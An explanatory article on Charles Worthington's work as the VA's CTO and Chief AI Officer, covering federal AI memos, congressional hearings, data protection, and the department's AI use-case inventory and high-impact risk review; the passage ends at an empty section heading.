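# Charles Worthington on AI governance at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

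## Worthington's job at the VA and the rules he worked under

Charles Worthington is a software developer and product designer who served as Chief Technology Officer (CTO) of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and, from about the end of 2023, also as its Chief AI Officer. He left both posts in March 2026. The VA provides health care and benefits to military veterans and has more than 400,000 employees. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs its hospitals and clinics, which make up the largest integrated health system in the country. Worthington worked outside VHA, in the department's Office of Information and Technology (OIT).

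As Chief AI Officer, Worthington had to account to Congress for the VA's use of AI. Throughout his time in the job, people disputed whether the VA was ready for the technology at all, whether a public list of its AI uses and a federal risk review were enough to govern it, and whether the tools delivered what he said they did.

### Before the AI post

Worthington joined the government in 2013 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, in a program that places technologists in federal agencies. He then advised the US chief technology officer and, after the health-insurance website HealthCare.gov failed at launch, helped create the US Digital Service, a White House team of engineers and designers who fix government software. He co-wrote the team's Digital Services Playbook and led the recruiting of more than 150 people. According to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs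 agency*, he stayed nearly three years, part of that time as acting deputy administrator.

Worthington moved to the VA in May 2017. The department relaunched its website, VA.gov, under his guidance in November 2018 and released its main mobile app in 2021. In a farewell post quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure*, he wrote that the Office of the CTO "didn't exist" when he arrived and that the VA's digital team had no "institutional home". By the time he left, the team had more than 100 engineers, designers, architects and product managers.

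Worthington's background was not in medicine or machine-learning research, and this showed in how he talked about AI. In an October 2024 Nextgov/FCW interview, *VA's head of AI sees his role as a 'bridge' to future use*, he guessed that in ten years most software would contain features people now label as AI. He saw the Chief AI Officer's job, for now, as getting the government to that point by updating the ways it already manages technology. Like a product designer, he started with a problem, such as doctors burning out on paperwork, and then looked for a tool that fit.

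### The Chief AI Officer's duties

The date of his appointment is not entirely clear. On January 29, 2024, Worthington told a House subcommittee under oath that he was the agency's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role* mistakenly treated a hearing before a different House subcommittee on February 15 as the first public mention of the title. The trade press may have missed the January testimony because the printed witness list in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025) gives only his older title.

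Worthington had the job by late January 2024, two months before the final federal rule on the post. President Biden had called for Chief AI Officers across the government in an October 2023 executive order. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI rules for federal agencies by memorandum, published a draft of its instructions on November 1, 2023, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The VA evidently worked from that draft. In January, Worthington told the subcommittee that the department was following OMB's guidance by setting up an AI governance committee under himself and the deputy secretary. This evidence is consistent with his being appointed between the October order and the January hearing.

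OMB told the new officers to coordinate their agency's use of AI, promote AI innovation, and manage the risks. The last two duties can conflict, since the same official is expected to get AI into use and to recognize when it shouldn't be used. Worthington described the work mostly as coordination. He advised the department's leaders and handled AI business through the governance council, which had four streams of work, including one on training staff.

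Worthington had a small staff and limited authority. In the October 2024 interview, he said that about five full-time employees on his own team worked on AI, and that he still reported to the chief information officer, as he had before he received his second title. Internal emails from spring 2025, released under the Freedom of Information Act, illustrate the limits on his authority. Worthington (2025), in *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders*, asked for clearance to send an update on new federal policy to the members of his own governance council. He first asked on April 10 and asked again on April 22, because he wanted the department's AI leaders "moving out" on the president's policy.

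### OIT and VHA

Most of the VA's AI was outside Worthington's office. When he testified in September 2025, 82 percent of the department's AI use cases (individual applications, such as a model that flags patients at risk of suicide) came from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). VHA also had its own AI organization, the National AI Institute, which was founded in 2019, before Worthington's post existed. The institute's director, Gil Alterovitz, was also VHA's Chief AI Officer, so for a time the VA had two Chief AI Officers, Alterovitz for VHA and Worthington for the whole department.

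The institute did research and early trials. Worthington (2024), in *Statement of Charles Worthington*, described a network of centers in Washington, Long Beach, Kansas City and Tampa, where data scientists and clinicians developed AI, tried it in hospital operations and tested ways to check its quality. The institute also used AI Tech Sprints, which were short competitions for outside developers. Alterovitz told the January 2024 hearing that a sprint produces something in 90 days, that a few of the results had gone on to pilots in up to four or so medical centers, and that scaling up came after the pilots. His institute was then involved in 15 to 20 projects, of which he said "maybe like three" were in widespread use.

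OIT became involved when a system was about to go live. Every federal IT system needs an authority to operate, a formal security and privacy approval, before it is put into use. In the September 2025 hearing, which the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs published as *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Worthington insisted that "there is not a second set of rules for AI systems." The VA could therefore use a process that staff already knew, but that process covers security and privacy, not whether a model gives good medical advice.

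Matthew Rosendale, the Montana Republican who chaired the January 2024 hearing, asked who made the final decision on a proposed AI project. Worthington answered that proposals had so far gone to the VA's Data Governance Council, which considered the institute's assessments, and that the new committee would become the central body. Alterovitz added that, below that level, oversight committees were on trial at four medical centers and other work was taking place in VHA's regional networks. Neither of them named a person who made the final decision. Worthington said the VA was in the "early stages" of governing AI as a category of its own.

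During 2024, VHA combined several technology offices into a Digital Health Office, which took over some of the institute's AI capabilities. Worthington expected the new office to play a big part in governing health care AI, managing its risks and running pilots. He therefore answered to Congress for an AI portfolio that VHA, another part of the department, largely built and tested and helped to oversee.

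### The rules, from 2020 to 2025

The federal rules changed repeatedly while he was at the VA, though less than the change of presidents would suggest.

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies and told them to keep an inventory of their AI uses. The VA's answer to it, and to some later guidance, was the Trustworthy AI framework, which the department adopted in July 2023. Alterovitz (2023) listed what his institute had aligned it with: the 2020 order, the White House's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the VA's own data ethics framework and two orders on racial equity. The framework has six principles. AI at the VA should:

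- serve a clear purpose
- work, and do so safely
- keep data secure and protect privacy
- treat people fairly
- be transparent, with outputs that staff can explain
- stay under monitoring, with someone accountable for it

MeriTalk's *VA Launches New Trustworthy AI Framework* quotes Denis McDonough, then Secretary of Veterans Affairs, calling the framework the foundation on which the VA would "design, develop, acquire, and use AI systems". Alterovitz told the House that staff worked through a series of questions about each use case and judged whether it was consistent with the principles. On fairness, for instance, Worthington said the key was to understand the data behind a model and the outputs it gives for a set of inputs. The principles are broad, so staff still have to rely heavily on their own judgment when they answer the questions.

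Three months after the VA adopted the framework, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. The order called for Chief AI Officers and required the VA to hold AI Tech Sprints. The department opened a sprint on two burdensome clerical tasks, writing up clinical visits and processing paper medical records. It set aside nearly $1 million for contracts and software licenses and planned another $1 million in prizes.

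On March 28, 2024, OMB issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (Young, 2024). Agencies had to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days, write an AI strategy, manage risks and publish an inventory every year, according to the memo's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The memo also set minimum safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Young, OMB's director, cited two acts of Congress, which a new president could not repeal alone, as well as Biden's order.

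Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and signed his own, Executive Order 14179, whose stated aim was American dominance in AI. On April 3, OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which replaced M-24-10 and merged the earlier memo's two risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A companion memo, M-25-22, covered buying AI. In the announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in AI adoption.

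Worthington first told colleagues what he thought of the memo on April 4, little more than an hour after OMB circulated it among agency AI chiefs. He wrote that it kept "many of the same requirements as the old memo (but slimmed down)" and amounted to an instruction to continue but "go faster". In his summary, a Chief AI Officer managed the inventory, categorized use cases, set strategy and encouraged adoption. He didn't list risk management, but the note was hasty, and his later draft for the governance council mentions continuous monitoring and human review. By April 10 he was telling a senior colleague that the new memos were "helpful for us" and streamlined the VA's requirements "quite a bit".

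He was writing to people whose approval he needed, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat, but his comparison of the two memos is sound. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* lists a strategy, risk practices for high-impact AI and a Chief AI Officer among the new requirements, all of which had counterparts in the previous year's memo. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also finds similar elements in the two memos, but describes the newer model as more flexible and agency-driven. This flexibility left more to the judgment of VA officials, including Worthington.

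### Three hearings

Worthington appeared before the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs to speak about AI three times, always with someone from VHA beside him.

| Date | Subcommittee | Subject | VHA officials with him on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2024 | Technology Modernization | Data privacy and AI at the VA | Gil Alterovitz |
| February 15, 2024 | Health | The current state and future possibilities of AI at the VA | Gil Alterovitz, Carolyn Clancy |
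| September 15, 2025 | Technology Modernization | Using AI to advance VA care | Evan Carey |

The first hearing was the subcommittee's third on privacy, and Rosendale opened it by discussing the VA's record of data breaches. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a physician and Iowa Republican, chaired the second hearing. She said at the start of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025) that she wanted to concentrate on AI's potential. By the third hearing, Evan Carey, the institute's acting director, had taken Alterovitz's place. The witnesses included Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

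Worthington's language changed between the second and third hearings. In both 2024 hearings he said the VA was taking "a measured approach". In September 2025 he said it would "aggressively deploy" AI while keeping strong controls, and the first of the five priorities he listed was to expand AI across the workforce. The tools had improved a good deal in those nineteen months, but the new wording also matches M-25-21, which he had summed up in an April email as "be aggressive in seizing AI opportunity", with common-sense safeguards.

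### Departure and succession

Worthington announced on LinkedIn on March 12, 2026, that he was stepping down after nearly nine years at the VA. He did not name his next employer, saying only that he planned to keep building with AI "at scale".

The post also summarizes what he thought his team had achieved. According to MeriTalk's *VA CTO, CAIO Charles Worthington Departs Agency* (2026), he wrote that access to generative AI had gone from less than 1 percent of VA employees to 100 percent in one year. Clinical decision support tools, which advise clinicians on patients' care, had reached 110,000 clinicians, and ambient scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note, had reached more than 2,500 providers. He added that AI document processing was helping VHA eliminate a backlog of 70,000 applications, and he called the VA's list of AI uses, which by then had 367 entries, "one of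 the most transparent AI inventories in health care".

Apart from the backlog figure, these numbers measure how many people have access to the tools, not whether employees use the assistant or what happened to the clinicians' patients.

The VA split Worthington's two jobs between two people. George Waddington became acting CTO on March 16, and Kimberly McManus, who had been Worthington's deputy for AI, became acting Chief AI Officer. McManus was still acting on September 2, 2026, when she said at an industry event that the VA would soon roll out more general-purpose AI tools and spend more on teaching staff to use them. MeriTalk covered the event, as did GovCIO Media & Research in *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*.

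## Whether the VA was ready to adopt AI

### The case for adoption

Worthington argued for AI from the perspective of someone who buys and maintains software. In both of his 2024 appearances before the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, he called it a "generational shift" in how computer systems work and what they can do, and compared it to cloud computing and the rise of smartphones. He said the VA would have to invest in and adapt its technology, as with those earlier shifts.

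Much of the VA's AI would come through its suppliers, who were adding it to products the department already used. In February 2024, Worthington gave the example of ClearRead, a tool that helps radiologists read chest CT scans. In September 2025, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked him whether the VA should get its sites communicating with each other before it brought in AI. Worthington, speaking only for himself, answered that the VA could not afford to delay, "because AI is here, whether we are ready or not."

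Worthington's best argument is that a department that declines to adopt AI will still get it in new versions of products it bought years ago, and will then have fewer staff who know how to check it.

Opening the January 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Rosendale said AI was "being embedded into all sorts of software" and worried that the VA, which was used to operating in isolation, would lose that protection. He said thousands of contractors and partner companies had access to veterans' data, and controlling how they applied AI would be "extremely difficult". If AI does arrive through purchasing, the VA can't opt out or fully control how quickly it adopts AI, and any weakness in how it supervises contractors becomes more serious.

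Worthington preferred to start with a problem, and he named clinician burnout and mental health to Congress. He wanted AI to add to what existing employees could do, which meant teaching them its limits as well as its uses.

Worthington had a receptive audience on burnout. Gregory Murphy, a urologist and North Carolina Republican, told the February 2024 hearing that writing medical records was the bane of doctors' existence. He said software that finished the notes and orders by the time the doctor left the room would be a "quantum leap". Carolyn Clancy of VHA replied that the VA was testing such software, and that staff who had looked at one company's product were "wildly excited".

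But Murphy doubted the timing. The VA was still replacing its electronic health record. The new system had reached only four or five sites, and clinicians were struggling to learn it. Murphy said adding AI meant trying "to walk and chew gum at the same time". Worthington agreed that AI tools had to fit into clinicians' existing work and reduce clicks, or they would be one more thing to open and check.

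### From a measured approach to aggressive deployment

In February 2024, Julia Brownley, a California Democrat and the health subcommittee's ranking member, asked how the VA compared with private health care and teaching hospitals. Worthington put it "right in the middle of the pack". Clancy thought it might be a little further up. Alterovitz said the VA was well ahead on medical devices but was still working on tools that had to connect several systems and several parts of the department.

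Worthington said he wanted a measured approach so that the VA would know how to monitor AI tools for safety before it deployed them more broadly. Miller-Meeks had just given the hearing a good reason for this by describing a promising AI tool for detecting sepsis, used outside the VA, that had raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients and still missed 67 percent of diagnosed cases.

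In his spoken statement to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs in September 2025, Worthington promised to "aggressively deploy" AI. His written statement for the same hearing is milder and describes the VA as "working rapidly to seize this opportunity". In both, the VA now meant to become a leader in AI, a higher ambition than the middle of the pack.

| Workstreams, January 2024 | Priorities, September 2025 |
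|---|---|
| Governance | Transparent and effective governance |
| Several high-priority use cases | Investment in the most promising projects |
| AI workforce development | An AI-ready workforce |
| AI infrastructure | No separate priority, though his spoken version of the investment priority covers data and infrastructure |
| No counterpart | Wider access to AI across the workforce |
| No counterpart | Redesign of high-impact workflows around AI and automation |

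Governance went from first on the list to last. The order alone proves little, since he still called governance essential to keeping veterans' trust.

The larger change, shown in the last two rows, is from a 2024 plan to carry out several chosen projects to a 2025 plan to give AI to everyone and rebuild some of the department's work around it. But Worthington's January 2024 statement had already described AI at the VA as at a "transition point", where projects would leave the lab and become systems for the whole department. He described the same security approval in both years.

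Miller-Meeks complained in February 2024 that she could find little information on the VA's progress toward the four objectives in its published AI strategy. She asked whether the department would publish key performance indicators. Worthington said that the VA would update the strategy in the coming year and that having the indicators "would be a great idea".

In his September 2025 statement, Worthington set two targets for the following twelve months: extending generative AI to 100 percent of VA staff and bringing 100 percent of the VA's high-impact uses up to the administration's standards. In his spoken statement, he said all employees already had access, which would mean the VA had met the first target before he announced it. Congress could not tell from either target whether veterans were getting better care or faster decisions.

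### Old systems and 172 facilities

Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, the ranking Democrat at the September 2025 hearing, said she was excited by AI's potential but was not convinced that the VA was ready to deploy it. She said a hearing on AI felt "like a distraction" when the department was "struggling with the basics" and working with "a crumbling IT infrastructure".

Her example was a report that April from the VA's inspector general, which found an automated tool ineffective in helping claims staff assign the correct effective date to certain benefit claims. She feared that a rush to automate in VHA would produce similar errors and put patients at risk. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, a Florida Democrat, had asked Worthington about the VA's claims automation in January 2024, after her staff visited a site and found employees' opinions of the automation inconsistent. He said he was not personally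 familiar with the project. That is a notable gap for a department-wide Chief AI Officer, though he was new to the title.

Luttrell complained that the VA's 172 facilities were "172 different silos" that communicated poorly. The VA had spent almost $16 billion trying to put electronic health records into them. Worthington believed that facilities across the country were using AI, but Luttrell had heard from several that had none because they lacked the infrastructure. Worthington conceded that standardizing systems was a challenge and said many sites had begun to use AI-assisted medical devices. Both men may have been right, because a device with built-in AI relies much less on a hospital's IT than software that has to draw on records from several systems.

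Their real disagreement was over whether the repairs had to come before AI adoption. Sid Ghatak, an outside witness who advised an AI trade association and had worked in the federal government, said that bad or missing data was the main reason technology projects failed, and that an agency had to solve the problem across the whole organization. Mohammad Ghassemi of Michigan State University, another outside witness, agreed that the VA needed a single way to represent its data, but said that AI could do much of the tedious work of aligning mismatched records. If he is right, the VA can repair its data and adopt AI at the same time.

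Worthington's evidence was REACH VET, a model that flags patients at high risk of suicide. The VA built it on a central warehouse of data from all its medical centers, so data silos had not stopped the department from building a national tool. Luttrell then asked whether a clinic in Conroe, Texas, could query that central data about a veteran it was treating. "It gets complicated quickly," Worthington said. Pooled data lets the VA build a model, but getting the results to clinicians in each hospital is a separate job, and Luttrell's objection still applies to that job.

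For that job, Worthington proposed standard tools that every site could use, such as VA GPT, the department's internal assistant. Cherfilus-McCormick reminded him that standardization had not been one of the VA's strengths and asked how confident he was. He said he was confident in the approach. The VA would run structured pilots, use the results to decide what to buy, and then deploy one product across the department so that each medical center didn't buy its own version. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate purchasing, but it does less for a site whose existing systems can't run the chosen product.

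### Staff, money and leadership

Carol Harris of GAO gave the most specific evidence against the VA's readiness. OIT had reduced its staff by 931 and requested almost $300 million less for fiscal year 2026 than for the year before, while undergoing a major restructuring. GAO had 26 open recommendations on how the VA managed its IT. One concerned the skills of the IT workforce, of which the department had no comprehensive record. Harris said officials could not work out what they needed "if they do not know what they have".

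VA officials had similarly told GAO that they had trouble training their staff and getting the computing resources and money that generative AI requires. They also said that existing federal AI policy could be an obstacle, which supported the case for the looser rules that Worthington had welcomed.

Budzinski asked Worthington whether the VA could take on more AI alongside its other modernization projects with its existing funding and staff. He thought it had the resources for high-impact AI, "but it is a tough environment", in which everything competed with everything else. He said the VA had to prioritize whatever would help veterans most. He didn't contest Harris's figures. In his written statement, he listed retaining AI experts and the cost of scaling up commercial tools among the VA's challenges, and asked Congress for full funding instead of another stopgap budget.

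OIT was short of staff before the cuts. In January 2024 Worthington called it "pretty tight" on staff and said it was hard to start new things while running all the existing ones. In both years he proposed to fix this by recruiting. He thought the VA's mission would attract technologists who had better-paid options, and he relied on federal fellowship programs, including the one through which he had entered government himself. He said in-house experts would also make the VA a better purchaser. A handful of good recruits could well improve its buying decisions, but they could not replace 931 people.

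His appeal to priorities was also weak because the VA had no confirmed chief information officer, the official who sets priorities among its IT projects. Harris called the vacancy "hugely problematic". GAO had found that large IT projects need steady leadership over three or four years. Budzinski linked the vacancy to AI projects proceeding separately, without a coherent strategy for the department.

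The VA's last confirmed chief information officer (CIO), Kurt DelBene, left in January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Nominates Gary Shatswell as CIO, Assistant Secretary at VA*. President Trump nominated Alan Boehme that June and Ryan Cote in July, but withdrew both nominations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Gary Shatswell as VA CIO*. Nextgov's *Trump nominates third VA CIO since the start of his administration* (2026) reported that he nominated Shatswell, an adviser to the VA secretary, in April 2026. Worthington had left by then, after spending his last fourteen months at the VA without a confirmed CIO above him.

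Shatswell appeared before the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2026) on June 3. He promised that creating a program management office would be one of his first tasks if confirmed (Graham, 2026, *VA CIO nominee vows to create program management office*). It is unclear whether the Senate has since confirmed him. Day-to-day leadership is more settled, since Paul Lawrence, the deputy secretary and acting chief information officer, put Zack Schwartz in charge of technology strategy and daily IT operations in February 2026, according to MeriTalk.

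Schwartz was still speaking for OIT in November. *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying that the time for "science experiments" was over and that OIT was expected to keep up with the pace of technology. Worthington's view in 2025 was similar. Schwartz also said that the financial costs of AI "are still unknown", so the VA has not yet answered Budzinski's question to Worthington about money.

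### Data protection

FedScoop's *VA leader eyes ‘aggressive deployment’ of AI as watchdog warns of challenges* reported that members of both parties also pressed Worthington on data security. He held that AI needed no separate rules, so he relied on the VA's existing ones in his defense.

The main one is the authority to operate, which the VA grants through a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Independent assessors review and test a system before it goes live, including any vendor hardware and software. The VA then fixes the weaknesses they find or reduces them to an acceptable level. Finally, an authorizing official decides whether the department can accept the remaining risk. Vendors do not help rate the risk or conduct the security audits.

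Contracts also restrict vendors that help train models. These vendors may use protected health information only for the purpose in their contract, and the work often takes place on systems the VA runs. Large language models usually come from the big cloud companies. Worthington said the VA used versions secured to government standards, in a dedicated environment within the department's security boundary.

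These rules are burdensome, which is some evidence that they are more than paperwork. Cloud services must also pass FedRAMP, a federal security program. Many health care companies barely know it because the VA is a small customer compared with the rest of American medicine. Charles Rockefeller, co-founder of the health software company CuraPatient, told the February 2024 hearing that his firm had spent more than two years and thousands of hours on certification and put 421 security controls in place. For a company like his, the VA was too slow to adopt AI. He warned that by the time the government completed a fixed-price contract, perhaps three years later, the technology might be out of date.

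The rules are weaker on what happens after approval. Tom Barrett, the Michigan Republican who chaired the 2025 hearing, asked how the VA made sure companies obeyed the ban on secondary use of veterans' data. Worthington described the review before launch and said partners had to "attest to and agree with" the requirements. The value of such a promise depends partly on what happens to a company that breaks it.

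In January 2024, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked what penalty a company would face if it released any of the VA's roughly 1,100 petabytes of sensitive information. Worthington deferred to John Oswalt, a deputy chief information officer, who said that he had seen the VA cancel contracts and that it would probably refer egregious cases to its inspector general. Self wanted severe sanctions written into policy and contracts in advance. Miller-Meeks supported financial penalties and pointed out that a hospital employee can lose their job for discussing a patient in an elevator.

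Self's example was Lighthouse, a VA program that lets outside partners' software connect to the department's data. He said that "claims sharks", companies that profit from veterans' benefit claims, had used it to make money from personal information. Worthington was not sure that the VA had called this a breach. As he understood it, during a review of all the partners, the department's lawyers had found that some were not complying with Title 38, the federal law on veterans' benefits, and the VA had removed them.

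The review caught the problem, which supports Worthington's approach. But the partners already had access by then, and removal was the only penalty he mentioned. Self argued that companies would learn to misuse the data, keep the benefit and accept removal. Neither Worthington nor Oswalt offered a stronger deterrent at the hearing.

The VA's data breaches are evidence for both sides. At Asheville, North Carolina, three people received files with the protected information of about 1,500 veterans. At Clarksburg, West Virginia, the medical center mailed 700 letters with Social Security numbers where the ZIP codes should have been. Neither incident involved AI, so it would be unfair to blame AI for the VA's privacy problem, but both were failures under the general privacy regime that Worthington proposed to rely on. In 2025 Harris added that the VA had reported needing more privacy officers.

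At that hearing, Budzinski raised the separate risk of data access by people inside the department. She named six employees she linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, and cited reports that they had access to VA data that might have been used for AI.

Worthington said he had "come across several of them" but was "not exactly clear on the relationship" with DOGE. He believed they were VA employees, and said that at points they "were introduced as also being part of the DOGE movement". Asked whether any of them had gained access to patient records or other identifiable information, he replied, "I am not aware." When Budzinski asked whether they had ever told him, or anyone he knew, to duplicate data sets, he answered only for himself, saying, "No, I was not."

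She then asked him to commit that no veteran's data had left the VA. He did not, but said that "as far as I understand", all VA employees followed the department's IT security procedures, and that this was a key priority. None of this shows that anyone misused data, and he may not have been the best official to ask. But an authority to operate covers a system, and Budzinski was asking what particular people had done with their access. Mark Takano, the full committee's ranking Democrat, had written to the VA in June about the six employees. At the end of the September hearing, Budzinski said Takano had received no response and asked Worthington to help get one.

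## The AI inventory and the review of high-risk uses

An authority to operate covers a system's security and privacy. To judge how a use of AI might affect veterans, Worthington relied on the AI use-case inventory, the list that every agency must publish each year. Every use had an entry and an owner so that VA officials could review it. The inventory was also the department's main way of telling veterans where it used AI.

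As GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, Congress had already made the list compulsory in December 2022, when the Advancing American AI Act turned an earlier presidential instruction into law. Agencies must list their current and planned uses of AI, share the list with other agencies and make it public. The totals therefore include uses that are only planned.

### How the review works

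The owner of each AI use registers it in the inventory. In an April 2025 draft message to the VA's AI leaders, released by the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025), Worthington wrote that his office would make sure owners understood and could meet "these new streamlined requirements". It would also look for ways to speed up the most promising uses and keep holding weekly office hours for owners with questions. His team had about five people working on AI, and the inventory had more than 200 entries, so the team could advise owners but had to leave much of the work to them.

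Officials then decide whether the use is high-impact. Under Vought's memo, M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a person checks the output. The memo also presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact. In health care, these include the medical functions of devices and anything that affects a patient's diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. An official who thinks one of these uses is not high-impact must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing, who can decide at any time that it is high-impact.

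A high-impact use needs testing and an impact assessment before it goes live. The tests have to reflect the results the agency expects in real conditions. If a vendor won't share its model, the agency can query the product and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The assessment covers:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with the existing process
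- the quality of the data and whether it suits that purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties

An independent reviewer must review the use before an official accepts the remaining risk. Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs in September 2025 that every AI use at the VA went through an impact assessment, which is more than the memo requires.

Once the AI is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who work with it and make sure people can step in. It also has to offer appeals and collect feedback from users and the public.

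If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must safely stop using it unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. He can grant one only after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would raise the overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. He can't delegate the decision. He must also renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and ensure that the agency publishes a summary.

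Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where practical. The VA's ambient scribe was being piloted when U.S. Medicine listed the tool's safeguards, which included all seven of the memo's minimum practices, from testing to public feedback.

These rules were a second set for high-impact AI, since M-25-21 states that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorizing an IT system. Worthington described them at the same hearing where he said there was no "second set of rules for AI systems". He was talking about security and privacy, and he was right about those.

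### What changed between the two memos

M-24-10 had one list of safeguards for all AI that could affect rights or safety, and an additional list for AI that could affect rights. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the merged category as simpler to assess and narrower in focus. The table compares M-24-10 with the memo that replaced it.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
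|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | Required | Required before an official accepts the risk |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Appeals and public feedback | Required for rights-impacting AI | Required for all high-impact AI |
| Action against discrimination | Separate duty to assess and reduce it, for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
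| Notice to a person about an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Opting out appears only as a condition for pilots, "when possible" |

OMB kept most of the engineering safeguards. It mainly cut the duties owed to the people affected by the AI, and legislators had been asking Worthington about those duties since January 2024.

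### Counting the uses

At the January 2024 hearing, Self told Worthington that the VA had given the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs a list of 128 AI uses and the Senate a list of 300, and had said that 21 were at an advanced stage. He asked why the numbers differed. Worthington called the inventory "a work in progress" and said the VA had compiled it at different times to comply with different OMB memos. Alterovitz offered to clarify what the numbers could mean, but Self said he didn't want speculation and wanted to know who was in charge.

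| Report | Total uses | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Worthington on the 2023 inventory | Over 100 | 40 |
| 2024 inventory | 227 (Worthington) or 229 (GAO) | 130 |
| 2025 inventory | 367 | 138 |

The difference between 227 and 229 is trivial, and when Luttrell put the higher figure to Worthington, he replied, "Yes, approximately." GAO's figure for 2023 matters more. Harris testified that the VA's uses had risen from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024, nearly a sixfold increase. But Worthington said the 2024 list had nearly 100 more entries than the one before, which puts the 2023 list at around 130, close to the 128 that Self had cited. Worthington had also given 40 as the number of uses in operation, so Harris was probably comparing the uses in operation in 2023 with the whole list for 2024. On Worthington's figures, the list grew by about three quarters.

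He was less careful about the inventory's history. In his written statement in September 2025, he said the VA had first released it in December 2024, but in his January 2024 statement he had already described a public website listing the VA's AI uses.

The VA published the 2025 inventory at the end of January 2026, a month late because of a government shutdown and the holidays. MeriTalk broke down the 367 entries by stage:

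- 138 deployed
- 21 in pilot
- 136 in pre-deployment, meaning that the VA was still developing or buying them
- 72 retired

Of the 367 entries, 295 had not been retired, and fewer than half of those were deployed. In the June article *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, Oliverio (2026) counted all 367 as operating, overstating the number by more than 200.

Nextgov/FCW reported in *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* that deployed uses had barely risen, from 130 to 138. The small increase is awkward for a department that had promised to deploy AI aggressively, but it understates the VA's activity. The VA had dropped almost a third of its 2024 list, so about 140 of the live entries must have been new. Some of the retired uses may also have been in operation a year earlier, in which case the VA launched more than eight tools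 to reach a net increase of eight.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much AI veterans encounter. GI Genius, which helps doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies, was in 106 facilities by February 2024, while another entry might be a trial at one hospital. The VA could greatly expand its use of AI without adding an entry. Worthington told MeriTalk in 2025 that the theme of the coming year would be scaling up the most promising uses.

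### Whether the VA ever rejected a use

An AI inventory is useful for governance only if someone can reject the uses it lists. In January 2024 Rosendale asked Worthington, "Has anyone ever rejected an AI use case?" Worthington began to say that he would have to go back, and Rosendale moved on to how the VA kept local and central decisions consistent.

Rosendale returned to the matter at the February hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs. He reminded Worthington that he had asked whether anyone in the VA had ever rejected an AI use, but then asked whether any veterans had refused to have AI used on them. Worthington said he was not aware of specific examples. He was answering the question about veterans, so it would be unfair to quote him as saying that the VA had never rejected an AI use. No one answered the original question at either hearing.

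Alterovitz had given a partial explanation in January. When his institute found that a project was inconsistent with the VA's principles for trustworthy AI, there was time to write a "consistency plan", and staff would keep going back with more questions and analysis. So the usual response to a failed review was to repair the project. That is reasonable for research, where delay does little harm, but it is a weaker safeguard for a tool that clinicians already use, unless someone sets a deadline for the repairs.

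The 72 retirements show that the VA does abandon AI projects, but the VA didn't explain why it dropped these. It said only that their "development and/or use has since been discontinued". An agency might retire a tool because it was unsafe, because it didn't work, or because the money ran out. One of the 72 was MARS, a tool for sorting IT tickets about the new health record by their risk to patients. It was still at the "initiated" stage in the 2024 inventory.

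M-25-21 has since decentralized the decision further. It tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the results of the AI use. According to U.S. Medicine, one VA AI leader told the department's inspector general that the VA took this guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The independent review is therefore important, because the people closest to a tool know it best but also have the most reason to want it approved.

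### Telling veterans

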